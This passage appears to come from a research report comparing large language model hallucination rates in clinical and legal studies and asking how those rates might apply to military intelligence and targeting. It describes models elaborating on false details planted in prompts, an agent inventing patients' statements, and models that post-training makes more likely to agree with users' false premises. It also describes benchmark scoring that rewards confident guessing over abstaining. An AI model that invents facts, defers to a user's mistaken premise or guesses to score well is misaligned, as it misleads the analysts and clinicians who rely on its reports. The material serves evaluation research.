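Clinicians make mistakes in summaries too. Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, had seven family doctors write 70 simulated patient records. For each record, GPT-4 and a second doctor from the group each wrote a summary of about 100 words. Three doctors who had not worked on that record then rated both summaries without knowing who had written them.

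In their comments, the raters identified 11 inaccuracies in GPT-4's summaries and 12 in the doctors'. They rated the doctors' summaries slightly higher overall, at 7.39 out of 10 compared with 7.00 for GPT-4's. GPT-4 was less likely to leave out important information but more likely to include unnecessary detail. It took a median of 16 seconds per record, whereas the doctors needed about seven minutes just to read one.

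The raters labelled only one of these errors a hallucination. GPT-4 had written that a doctor increased a patient's diabetes medication because the disease was getting worse, but the reason in the record was that the patient had tolerated the starting dose. No rater used the word for a doctor's mistake, so a count of "hallucinations" alone would have shown one for GPT-4 and none for the doctors, even though both made about the same number of errors.

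This comparison is useful but rough. Both counts of inaccuracies come from free-text comments rather than a check of every sentence, so they probably miss some. The raters also guessed the author correctly about 90% of the time, so their views of AI could have influenced their ratings.

When Asgari and colleagues had clinicians write notes from the transcripts, the clinicians' notes contained slightly more hallucinations than GPT-4's but fewer omissions. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* compared emergency physicians with a model at writing notes for handing a patient over to other staff. The physicians' notes scored 4.90 out of 5 for correctness and the model's 4.52. The physicians' notes received full marks in 91% of ratings, and the model's in 65%. GPT-4 was therefore about as accurate as a doctor at some summaries in 2023 and 2024,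 but that does not extend to every kind of clinical document.

### Treatment advice

Treatment advice resembles proposing a course of action more closely than summarising does, because the model must combine a patient's details with medical knowledge. *AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology* tested five systems on 50 cancer scenarios and found hallucinations in 3.3% of answers from OpenAI's o1-preview and 10.0% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the other three in between. But o1-preview's answers were completely comprehensive for only 8% of the scenarios, so its low hallucination rate may be partly due to how much it left out.

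Rates were much higher in *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, which tested six models on advice for stroke patients. The mean hallucination rate was 33.6% when a model worked alone and 20.6% when several AI agents divided the reasoning. Both studies concern treatment advice, so similar tasks can have very different rates.

AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, have more opportunities to invent facts. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* tested an agent called OpenManus on simulated patients. The agent invented patients' statements or measurement results 728 times, an average of 3.4 per scenario. A second model blocked 532 of these before they could affect the diagnosis. The remaining 196 affected the diagnosis in 70% of scenarios, because the agent had invented several in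 most scenarios.

Advice can be wrong without containing an invented fact. In February 2026, researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, published the first independent safety evaluation of a widely used AI health tool that had launched the month before. The tool may fail to direct users to emergency care in a significant number of serious cases, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). It could report every symptom correctly and still misjudge the urgency. A military course of action could likewise contain only true facts and still be a bad plan, which a low hallucination rate would not reveal.

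### False details in the question

In the studies of summaries, graders treated the supplied record as correct. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, tested what happens when the record is wrong. They wrote 300 short patient cases, each with one invented detail, such as a laboratory test or a disease. They gave the cases to six models and counted an answer as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the invented detail.

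The six models repeated or elaborated on the false medical detail planted in the prompt in 50% to 82% of cases. According to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, the researchers then added one line to the prompt warning the model that the information might be inaccurate. The average rate fell from 66% to 44%, and the rate for GPT-4o, the best of the six, fell from 53% to 23%. Removing randomness from the models' output made no significant difference.

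*New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5, by default, adopted or elaborated on the invented detail in 65% of runs, a higher rate than the older GPT-4o's. A cautionary prompt cut GPT-5's rate to 7.67%, well below GPT-4o's 23% with the caution. Which model appears more reliable therefore depends on whether the test includes the cautionary prompt.

Every case in the original test contained an invented detail, so the results do not show how often the caution would make a model doubt a rare but real one. That matters in intelligence work, where an unusual report is sometimes the important one.

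Other tests of this kind also found high rates. In *MHB*, which planted false details in medical dialogues and case reports, Claude 4 Sonnet did best, with a hallucination rate of 29.1%, and some open models exceeded 57%. In a later and larger study, researchers added one fabricated recommendation to real hospital discharge summaries. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports that current safeguards did not reliably distinguish fact from fabrication when a false claim was written in familiar clinical language.

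These results look inconsistent with Magesh and colleagues' legal study, in which the research tools were most accurate on questions with a false premise. One likely reason is that the false premise was the subject of the legal question, whereas the invented medical detail was one item among many in a patient's case. The legal tools could also search a database, and retrieval may help in medicine too. Heydari and Alavi describe a urology system that searched medical documents, found no support for a made-up disease called "Aadhises" and refused to answer.

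The rate for planted details applies only to inputs that contain one. If one patient record in 200 contained a false detail and a model elaborated on 66% of those details, about 0.3% of its answers would be wrong for this reason. False details in medical records are mostly accidental, but an enemy can plant them repeatedly, so they could affect a much larger share of inputs in intelligence work.

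An answer that accepts a planted detail is grounded in what the model was given but incorrect, like the answer about the freighter that had sailed. Asgari and colleagues' doctors would have passed a sentence that copied a false laboratory result from the transcript. Omar, Sorin and colleagues would have counted a hallucination if the model had built on that result. A model that follows its source closely can therefore score well on summaries but fail on planted details.

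### Descriptions of medical images

Some language models also describe images in sentences, so hallucination rates apply to them too. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* (von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, between December 2024 and March 2025. The test used 180 images, split equally between X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans.

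Each model interpreted every image twice, which produced 2,520 assessments. In one reading, the researchers asked only for the most likely diagnosis. In the other, they also gave the patient's age, sex and main complaint, and asked which finding in the image had led to the diagnosis. Two radiologists then checked whether the models had reported findings that were absent from the image.

The models fabricated findings in 74.4% of the assessments. The rate was 81.4% without the patient's details and 67.4% with them. (The paper also gives the rate without the details as 83.5%, but its count of 1,026 out of 1,260 comes to 81.4%.) Gemini 2.0 had the lowest overall hallucination rate, at 51.7%. The rate of correct diagnosis rose from 10.6% without the patient's details to 24.0% with them.

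The models often justified their diagnoses with the patient's symptoms or age without mentioning anything specific in the image, so the improvement does not mean that they interpreted the images better. Many invented findings also fitted the diagnosis the model had given. The radiologists judged 70% of the descriptions plausible for that diagnosis, whether or not the findings were in the image, and 96% for Gemini 2.0. A reader who checks only whether the description supports the diagnosis would miss these errors.

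A model that writes about satellite images could make the same mistake. If an analyst's prompt mentions a suspected missile site, the model might describe launchers because the prompt made them likely. The 74.4% figure can't serve as an estimate for that work, however, because satellite images look very different from MRI scans and the models tested are now old. The test also gave the models only one image from each examination, while radiologists normally see the whole series.

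Newer models do much better in exams. von der Stück and colleagues cite a radiology board examination with many images on which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 76.0%, slightly above the average human score of 72.9%. Exam questions are more structured than an open request for a diagnosis, so this score does not show that newer models have stopped inventing findings. Researchers who gave GPT-5 the images from an earlier study of GPT-4V concluded that the newer model was still far from ready for clinical use, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Doubts cast on clinical readiness of ChatGPT-5*.

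### Which rates can be compared

| Task | Unit | Models and date | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing references from memory | reference | GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3, Grok-4 (March 2026) | 55.0% with any error, 28.3% nonexistent |
| Writing notes from consultations | sentence | GPT-4 (2023 version) | 1.47% |
| Summarising clinical records | summary | Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 2% |
| Summarising trial abstracts | checked item | OpenAI model (autumn 2025) | 0–6.7% |
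| Summarising thrombectomy reports | summary | four small open models (2024) | 23–25% |
| Extracting clues from psychiatric notes | clue | open model (study from 2025) | 30.2% in Korean, 13.4% in English translation |
| Recommending cancer treatment | answer | five systems, including o1-preview (2024) | 3.3–10.0% |
| Responding to a planted false detail | answer | six models, including GPT-4o (study from 2025) | 66% on average, 44% with a caution |
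| Responding to a planted false detail | answer | GPT-5 (2025) | 65%, or 7.67% with a caution |
| Diagnosing from one image | assessment | seven models (December 2024 to March 2025) | 74.4% |

Comparisons within a row are the safest because the models did the same task and the same graders applied the same rules. They support the conclusions that DeepSeek-V3 invented fewer references than Grok-4 and that translation into English helped the Korean psychiatric model. Readers can also compare the two rows on planted details, with some care, because the second study repeated the first study's design on a newer model.

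The rows for clinical records and thrombectomy reports both use the summary as the unit. The gap between 2% and about 24% is too large to be due to chance. But the models differed in size, the records differed in language and subject, and the graders may have applied different standards, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of these.

The rate for consultation notes is per sentence, so it cannot be compared directly with either of the other two rates. As a rate per note, it could be as high as 35%, which is above the rate for thrombectomy summaries, but GPT-4's notes were also longer.

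The image and reference rows should not be compared with the summary rows to judge the models, because the tasks gave the models different material and the graders checked different things. Medical researchers also do not agree on a definition of hallucination, which Heydari and Alavi say makes it difficult to compare studies or estimate how common the problem is. Many studies do not count hallucinations. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer’s disease*, a review of 11 studies on dementia care, found only two that did.

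## What makes a model invent more or less

Hallucination rates in law and medicine ranged from below 2% to above 90%. Much of that spread comes from how rare the requested facts are, whether training rewarded guessing, which documents the model had, how the user worded the question and which model answered. Intelligence and targeting differ from legal and clinical work on most of these points, usually in ways that make hallucination more likely.

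### Rare facts

A model can learn that Paris is the capital of France because its training text repeats the fact many times. It has much less evidence for a fact that appears once, and none for one that never appears. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala used this observation in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* to derive a lower bound on how often a pretrained model hallucinates.

The bound uses an estimate by Alan Turing. Suppose somebody reads ten shipping notices. Four concern one freighter, four concern another, and two more ships appear once each. Two of the ten notices, or 20%, concern a ship seen only once. Turing's estimate is that the next notice has about a 20% chance of concerning a ship that has not appeared before. The estimate uses the share of notices, not the share of ships, which would be 50%.

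A pretrained model imitates its training text. If about 20% of new statements of some kind would report facts missing from that text, a model that imitates it well gives about 20% of its probability to statements it has never seen. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the model can't tell which unseen statements are true, and nearly all the plausible ones are false. About 20% of what it generates will therefore be false. In symbols:

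H ≥ M − C − ε

H is the hallucination rate, and M is the share of training statements whose fact appears only once in the training data. C is miscalibration, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days she gives a 30% chance of rain. ε is a correction that is small when the training set is large and falsehoods greatly outnumber facts. The proof assumes that every training statement is true, that the facts follow no pattern and that no unseen fact is much likelier than the others.

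Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". If each question has E possible wrong answers and the training set has N examples, then with at least 99% probability:

H ≥ M − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − C

If 20 million of 100 million statements of people's birthdays concern somebody mentioned only once, M is 20%. Each person has 364 possible wrong birthdays, so the second term is about 0.5 percentage points, and the third is about 1.5. A perfectly calibrated model must then be wrong at least 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model would be wrong no more than about 20.1% of the time, so the bound is close to the best achievable rate. With only 100,000 statements, the third term would be 33 points and the bound would set no minimum error rate.

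Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared. They trained very simple models, which choose each item based on the one before it, on 10,000 statements about films. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. This smaller rise is compatible with the bound because miscalibration also rose.

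When researchers trained language models on short biographies, repeating as little as 5% of the training examples reduced hallucination by up to 40% without lowering accuracy. Repetition makes a model overconfident about facts it has learned, which leaves less probability for invented ones. Developers commonly remove duplicates from training data. An agency that did this before training a model on its own reports could increase hallucination.

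The lower bound applies to pretrained models that answer from memory, and it does not make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that never hallucinates because it looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". Post-training can teach a model to abstain, though this makes it less well calibrated, and retrieval lets it look up facts.

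*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. The proof defines hallucination as any departure from the correct output. It rules out a model that answers everything correctly, but not one that declines when unsure.

Rarity also does not explain every error made from memory. The titles of published papers tend to appear many times in training text, in reading lists, web pages and CVs, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may lack the capacity to store every title, even if each one appears repeatedly.

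Another cause is unreliable recall. In *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026) asked ten small models questions about recurring events, repeating each question 150 times. The same model often gave both right and wrong answers to the same question. They conclude that the model had the knowledge but did not always retrieve it. They studied only questions that a model answered correctly several times, so their results can't show what share of all hallucinations has this cause.

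Intelligence work involves many rare facts. The public record may mention a minor unit's commander or a small vessel's owner once, if at all. Answering questions about such facts from memory is closer to the task GPT-4 faced with district court cases than with Supreme Court cases. Military reports are also full of unit names, hull numbers and coordinates. Alansari and Luqman (2026) report in *HalluScore* that names and numbers triggered hallucinations most often in their earlier tests of models in Arabic.

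In principle, an agency could estimate this part of the risk. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) points out that simple statistics of the training data are enough for this if the model is well calibrated. But the agency would need to get those statistics from the developer, and the models people use have had post-training, which tends to make them less well calibrated.

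### Rewards for guessing

A model that abstained on every rare fact would hallucinate much less, but it would do worse on most tests. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Under that scoring, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

They propose stating a confidence target, t, in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model has probability q of being right, its expected score for answering is:

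q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score is positive only if the model's confidence, q, is greater than the target, t, so the model should answer only then. If the model is 60% sure and the target is 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points and the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. With a target of 50%, a wrong answer loses 1 point and the expected score is 0.2, so it should answer.

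*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) showed how ordinary scoring can discourage a useful safeguard. The researchers gave four models 4,326 short factual questions. With the safeguard, a model answered each question twice and abstained if it found that the two answers disagreed. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores.

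| Model | Correct, without → with safeguard | Wrong, without → with safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The safeguard removed about two thirds of GPT-5's wrong answers, but a developer who adopted it would drop in any ranking based on accuracy. When the researchers then told the models the scoring rule, the models abstained more as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points and no safeguard, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better to decline every question. Developers have since released newer models, but the incentive to guess remains wherever tests reward only correct answers.

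Like benchmarks, the human ratings that developers use to train models can reward a plausible invention over an admission of ignorance. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

Training a model to follow a stated confidence target has proved difficult. An earlier method applied the t/(1 − t) penalty during training, but the models abstained about equally often whatever the target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to a step in the training algorithm. The algorithm compares several answers to the same question and divides the differences in their rewards by the rewards' spread. When a group contains only right and wrong answers, this division cancels the size of the penalty, so a 9-point penalty has the same effect as a 1-point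 penalty.

He and colleagues removed that step and gradually scaled down the rewards at high targets to keep training stable. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions on which their four-billion-parameter model abstained rose from 19% to about 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, nine points short of the highest target.

An agency that can't retrain a model could state in its prompts how correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions are scored, as *I-CALM* (2026) does. It would still have to test the result on its own questions. *CalibraRL* (2026) trained retrieval-augmented models to abstain when unsure, and the training carried over unevenly to other sets of questions.

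A general-purpose model has the same tendency to guess whether armed forces, lawyers or doctors use it, but the right confidence target, meaning how sure the model should be before it answers, varies widely between military tasks. An analyst looking for leads might accept answers that are only 50% likely to be right. If a wrong entry in a target file does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, the confidence target should be 99%.

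### How retrieval fails

Retrieval reduces the problem of rare facts because the model can read the answer instead of remembering it. According to *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, there is no clear statistical reason why a model must hallucinate about a document it has been given. If software can check each statement against the document, it can remove those the document doesn't support. Models still add unsupported statements, though, and the search can return the wrong material.

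The search may return the wrong document. Many systems rank passages by how closely they resemble the question, so a query about one frigate could return a report on its sister ship. The error rate then depends on whether the model guesses. Suppose the search finds the right report for 90% of questions and the model reads that report correctly 95% of the time. If the model abstains whenever the search fails, it misreads the report and answers wrongly on 4.5% of all questions. If it instead guesses wrongly each time the search fails, the error rate is 14.5%. Kalai and colleagues point out that ordinary scoring still rewards guessing when a search finds nothing conclusive.

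A document about the right subject may be out of date. In law, a later ruling or statute usually replaces an earlier one, and both are public. Yet one of the legal research tools relied on an abortion case that described an overturned ruling. A ship or missile launcher can move without anyone recording it, so an intelligence database may contain nothing that corrects an outdated report. Preferring the newest report helps only partly, because a report written on Wednesday may repeat an observation from Monday.

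The model can also draw an unsupported conclusion from the right document. If a report states that 12 trucks entered a depot, a model might write that the depot received ammunition. The citation would lead to a real and relevant report, and a hurried reader might not notice that it never mentions ammunition. Reasoning errors like this were common in Westlaw's research tool, and better search would not prevent them.

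Some mistakes occur even when the prompt contains everything the model needs. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK". In ten attempts it answered 2 or 3, though the right answer is 1. Models process text as tokens, which can span several letters, so letters are hard to count. More documents would not have helped DeepSeek-V3, but DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem step by step before answering, got the count right. An analyst who asks how many launchers appear in 30 reports also needs the model to count correctly, and to recognize when two reports describe the same launcher.

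Intelligence holdings probably make all three retrieval failures more likely than a legal database does. Different reports may use different names for the same unit, positions go out of date within hours, and fragmentary reporting leaves more gaps for a model to fill.

### False premises in the question

A question that assumes something false can make a model more likely to hallucinate. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a text that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named". No true continuation exists, but a list of names fits the pattern. Training text contains many such lists and few where the writer stops to say that the things being listed do not exist.

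Post-training can make a model more likely to agree with the user. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* notes that human raters prefer responses that agree with them. A model trained on their ratings may therefore learn to accept a false premise instead of correcting it. The high hallucination rates for medical cases with a planted false detail are consistent with both mechanisms, though that experiment did not separate them.

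In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) tested how 17 models respond to false premises in computer programming. They wrote 270 requests that no program could satisfy. Some asked for something mathematically impossible, and others named software that does not exist. They counted a response as a hallucination if it contained code or claims with no basis in reality. The models hallucinated on 54% of the requests and refused 31%. In most of the remaining cases they gave a sound answer, for example by correcting a misspelt name.

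The wording of the request made a large difference. Models hallucinated on 64% of requests presented as an example for internal documentation, compared with 43% of those from somebody learning the programming language and 44% of those introduced as a "quick question". Rates were in between for requests that mentioned a deadline or said a senior colleague had asked. Each request had only one wording, so these figures compare different requests, but the order stayed the same when the researchers adjusted for the type of request.

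Obvious mistakes were easier for the models to catch than plausible ones. They hallucinated on 14% of requests that misspelt the name of a package (ready-made software that programmers reuse), but on 94% of requests that named a correctly spelt but nonexistent JavaScript package. Two thirds of all hallucinations came with no warning. In another 19%, the model warned that something might not exist or might be impossible, then wrote the code anyway.

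Greater caution might not have made the models less useful. Dasu and colleagues also gave them 91 similar requests that were possible to satisfy, and the models wrongly refused only once in 1,547 attempts.

An analyst's prompt often contains a hypothesis. Suppose an analyst asks a model to summarise the evidence that a brigade is preparing to withdraw, when the brigade is rotating its troops. Fuel deliveries and truck convoys fit both explanations, but the prompt mentions only withdrawal. In a system with retrieval, the word "withdraw" may also bias the search towards reports that mention withdrawal. The summary could cite a real report for every movement and still wrongly conclude that the brigade is preparing to withdraw.

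The analyst may then take the summary as independent support for the hypothesis, even though the hypothesis shaped it. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* describes the same danger for scientists. When researchers present an interpretation and ask for feedback, models tend to agree, which compounds confirmation bias. The analyst can avoid giving the model the conclusion by asking what the brigade is doing and which reports disagree.

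Military requests may lead models to accept false premises more often than lawyers' questions do. Staff work consists largely of routine taskings, such as "prepare a summary of the regiment's air defences", which presupposes that the regiment has air defences. These taskings also resemble the wording that produced the most hallucinations in the programming study.

### Larger and newer models

Dasu and colleagues also compared 17 models by size, from 6.7 billion to 671 billion parameters. All were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

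| Size of model | Impossible tasks | Plausible things that do not exist | Nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion parameters (4 models) | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion (8 models) | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more (5 models) | 32% | 61% | 85% |

The figures are hallucination rates, and the last column is a subset of the one before it. Larger models were much better at recognising impossible tasks, but improved far less at avoiding plausible inventions.

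The theory of rare facts suggests why. A model can recognise many impossible tasks from general principles that textbooks repeat, but it cannot infer from such principles whether anyone has published a package called "dotenv-vault-lite". No such package exists, yet when a user on a deadline asked for help with it, DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied installation instructions, configuration options and a security tip. Sixteen of the 17 models failed on the same request.

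Size explains only part of the improvement, because the smallest models were also the oldest, from 2023 and 2024. The fairest comparison is between two versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss, which share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. Both hallucinated on 46% of all requests. The larger one hallucinated slightly less on impossible tasks (26% against 30%) but about as often when asked about plausible things that do not exist (80% against 79%). DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, hallucinated on 53% of all requests, compared with 37% for a 2024 model about a twentieth of its size.

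MiniMax-M3, a large model from 2026, did much better than the others on plausible inventions, with a rate of 31%, and had the lowest overall rate, at 23%. However, on 28 of 361 requests, including some that could be satisfied, it used its entire output limit on reasoning and never answered. Reasoning alone did not guarantee improvement. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 hallucinated on 68% of the requests, almost twice the rate of a model of the same size that does not reason before answering.

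Differences between requests explained more of the variation in outcomes (34%) than differences between models (15%). These results may not hold for the strongest commercial models, which the study did not include. Independent tests show large improvements among those models. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a much lower hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Open-weight models are still relevant to armed forces because they can run on a closed network without sending classified material to a company. Even a large open-weight model might reject a plan that sends tanks across a bridge too weak to carry them, yet describe the equipment and commander of a plausible-sounding regiment that does not exist.

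## Carrying a rate from one field to another

Suppose a planner knows that a language model hallucinated on 20% of legal research questions, and wants to know how often it will do so when an analyst asks it about shipping in a foreign port. To use the 20% as an estimate, the planner has to assume four things:

- the armed forces will use the same kind of model
- the model will do the same kind of task
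- the military questions will be as hard as the legal ones
- graders would count errors in the same way.

If any of these is false, the military rate could be higher or lower, and we can't tell from the legal study by how much. Maxwell Air Force Base's *Trust But Verify* summarises a US Air Force paper that makes a weaker version of this inference. The paper compares language models for military decision support using existing benchmarks of truthfulness, robustness and other qualities, and concludes that some models are more "mission fit" than others. That conclusion requires the models to rank in the same order in military work, but doesn't require their error rates to stay the same.

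### The system around the model

A hallucination rate for a chatbot or research tool describes the whole system. That system includes the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), the developer's standing instructions, any search engine and documents, and any filters that check or block answers.

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, measured how much difference web search makes. They asked models difficult questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and another model added two follow-up questions to each conversation. Except on the programming questions, the models had to cite a source for every factual claim. An automated judge looked for the sources and counted a claim as hallucinated if its source did not exist or did not support it.

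| Hallucinated claims | Law | Research papers | Medical guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% |

Web search cut Opus 4.5's hallucination rate on medical guidelines by about two thirds, but it did not help GPT-5.2-thinking with law, where the rate rose by two points, a change small enough to be due to chance. A planner therefore can't assume that adding search will reduce a model's rate by a standard amount.

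Minor features of a system can also affect its hallucination rate. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they retrieved, so a model could find the right paper but not read it. GPT models cited research papers more often, while Claude models relied more on encyclopaedic sources. Fan and colleagues think this probably explains why the two differed in how often their sources supported their claims. A tool that opened PDFs might lower the hallucination rate without changing the model's weights.

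A force that licenses or steals a model's weights does not get a legal research product's database, search engine or filters. If it runs the weights on their own, closed-book tests are the better guide. Fan and colleagues tested four versions of open-weight models without web search, because the models' interfaces did not support it. These hallucinated on 56% to 70% of legal claims and 88% to 95% of medical ones. The questions were deliberately hard, so the rates would probably be lower in everyday use. A force could also build its own database and filters around the weights. That system might be more reliable than the legal product, but the force would have to test it to find out.

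### Task, difficulty and scoring

The same system's hallucination rate depends on the task. *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models from 2023 and 2024 on nine tasks. GPT-4 hallucinated 3% of the facts in its summaries of news articles and 13% of those in its biographies. On yes-or-no questions, such as whether 7,411 is a prime number, its rate was 86%. A planner therefore needs a separate civilian counterpart for each military task.

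Some military tasks have no good counterpart in law or medicine. Assembling a target file can take many steps, but *LexAgentHallu* (2026) points out that earlier legal tests scored only single answers. Studies of legal and medical text also give no guidance on video. In *HALP* (2026), eight models that accept both images and text averaged a 6.9% error rate when reading text in images, but 46.9% on questions about time and video.

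The difficulty of the questions can matter as much as the task. In *HalluScan* (2026), small models hallucinated on 2.5% of school science questions, 74% of general questions on many subjects, and 93% of questions in TruthfulQA, which were chosen because people often answer them with a common misconception. None of these sets requires legal or medical training, so a change of profession can't explain the differences in these rates.

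Published test questions may also be easier for a model than they look, because it may have seen them in training. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, had GPT-4o reword 100 exam questions to describe the key people and things indirectly, without changing the correct answers. Across six models, accuracy on the law questions fell from 63.5% to 43.7%, while accuracy on history fell by only two points.

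Reddy M and Karmakar attribute the drop to models relying on familiar wording. Some of it may instead occur because an indirect description can make a question vaguer. GPT-4o, which had written the new versions, was the only model whose overall accuracy did not fall. The law result also rests on only about 17 questions. But an agency's internal questions have never been online, so a model would get no help from having seen them before.

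Fan and colleagues also ran a smaller test, with 350 short questions about the arts, geography, history, research and science, to separate the effect of the field from that of rarity. Hallucination did not seem to depend on the field. Models did worse on obscure artworks and papers than on ones the researchers had made up, which the models more often declined to discuss. The researchers suggest that obscure items leave some trace in the training data, so a guess has a chance of being right. Models do not always recognize made-up items, as Dasu and colleagues' results on nonexistent software packages show, but a model might still do worse on a regiment that appears in a few public documents than on one that appears in none.

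The last assumption is that the rates are scored the same way. Most of the legal questions in *HalluHard* come from Magesh and colleagues' study, in which Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of its answers in 2024. GPT-5.2-thinking with web search, a much newer system, has a rate of 35.6% in *HalluHard*. This does not show that the newer system is worse, because *HalluHard* counts claims instead of answers, includes follow-up questions and requires a citation for every claim. It also uses an automated judge, which agreed with human graders 88% of the time on whether a source supported a claim.

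Other choices by graders can change a rate. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) found that automated labels based on faithfulness to a reference text tend to mark correct answers as hallucinations. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) reports that results on several benchmarks, including a medical one, are highly sensitive to prompt wording. In some fields, graders may be unable to agree on an answer key. Alansari and Luqman left law out of their Arabic benchmark because legal rules differ so much between Arab countries.

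### Reweighting by type of task

If military and civilian users differ only in their mix of tasks, a planner can correct for the difference with the same kind of weighted average as for hard and routine legal questions:

military rate = sum over task types of (share of military work × hallucination rate for that type)

In a hypothetical example, a model hallucinates on 2% of summaries, 20% of questions answered with retrieval and 60% of closed-book questions. A headquarters uses it mostly for summaries and for questions about documents in its database. A forward unit often loses its connection to the database, so half of its requests are closed-book questions.

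| Type of task | Rate | Headquarters: share of work | Contribution to overall rate | Forward unit: share of work | Contribution to overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising | 2% | 50% | 1.0 points | 20% | 0.4 points |
| Questions with retrieval | 20% | 40% | 8.0 points | 30% | 6.0 points |
| Closed-book questions | 60% | 10% | 6.0 points | 50% | 30.0 points |
| All tasks | | 100% | **15.0%** | 100% | **36.4%** |

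The forward unit's hallucination rate is more than twice the headquarters' rate, although the rate for each task is the same in both places. Closed-book questions make up 10% of the headquarters' work but account for 40% of its hallucinations. A force that wants to use the formula therefore needs a record of what its staff ask the model to do.

The formula can also give a range for the overall rate when some tasks have no civilian counterpart. Suppose 30% of the headquarters' work has none, and the 50/40/10 mix describes the other 70%. The tasks with counterparts contribute 0.7 × 15 = 10.5 percentage points. The overall rate is then between 10.5%, if the model never hallucinates on the remaining tasks, and 40.5%, if it always does.

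This range is 30 points wide because 30% of the work is unknown. For the forward unit, the same assumption gives a range from about 25.5% to 55.5%. Even a rough test of the unknown tasks would narrow both ranges, while more precise studies of lawyers or doctors would not. If a test showed that the model hallucinates on 10% to 50% of the unknown tasks, the headquarters' range would shrink to between 13.5% and 25.5%.

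Reweighting corrects only for the mix of tasks. It assumes that summarising intercepts is as easy for the model as summarising medical records, and that graders would count errors the same way in both fields. The rates must also be measured in the same unit.

### Rates across fields

Studies that test the same model in several fields can show whether its hallucination rate stays the same. *Hunt Instead of Wait* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduced DDR-Bench, a benchmark in which a model explores a database without a set question, as an analyst might. The model receives the name or number of a company or person and two tools for querying and analysing data. It decides what to look for and when to stop, then reports what it found. The benchmark covers the annual filings of 100 American companies, data from the wearable devices of 91 people, and the hospital records of 100 patients.

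The researchers sampled 1,850 findings from ten models. They counted a finding as hallucinated if it contained a correct fact that the model could not have inferred from its inputs. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Company filings | Wearable data | Hospital records |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 2.86% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 4.98% | 1.11% | 6.15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.56% | 0% | 0% |
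| Kimi-K2 | 5.56% | 5.71% | 0% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 7.69% | 0% | 9.09% |

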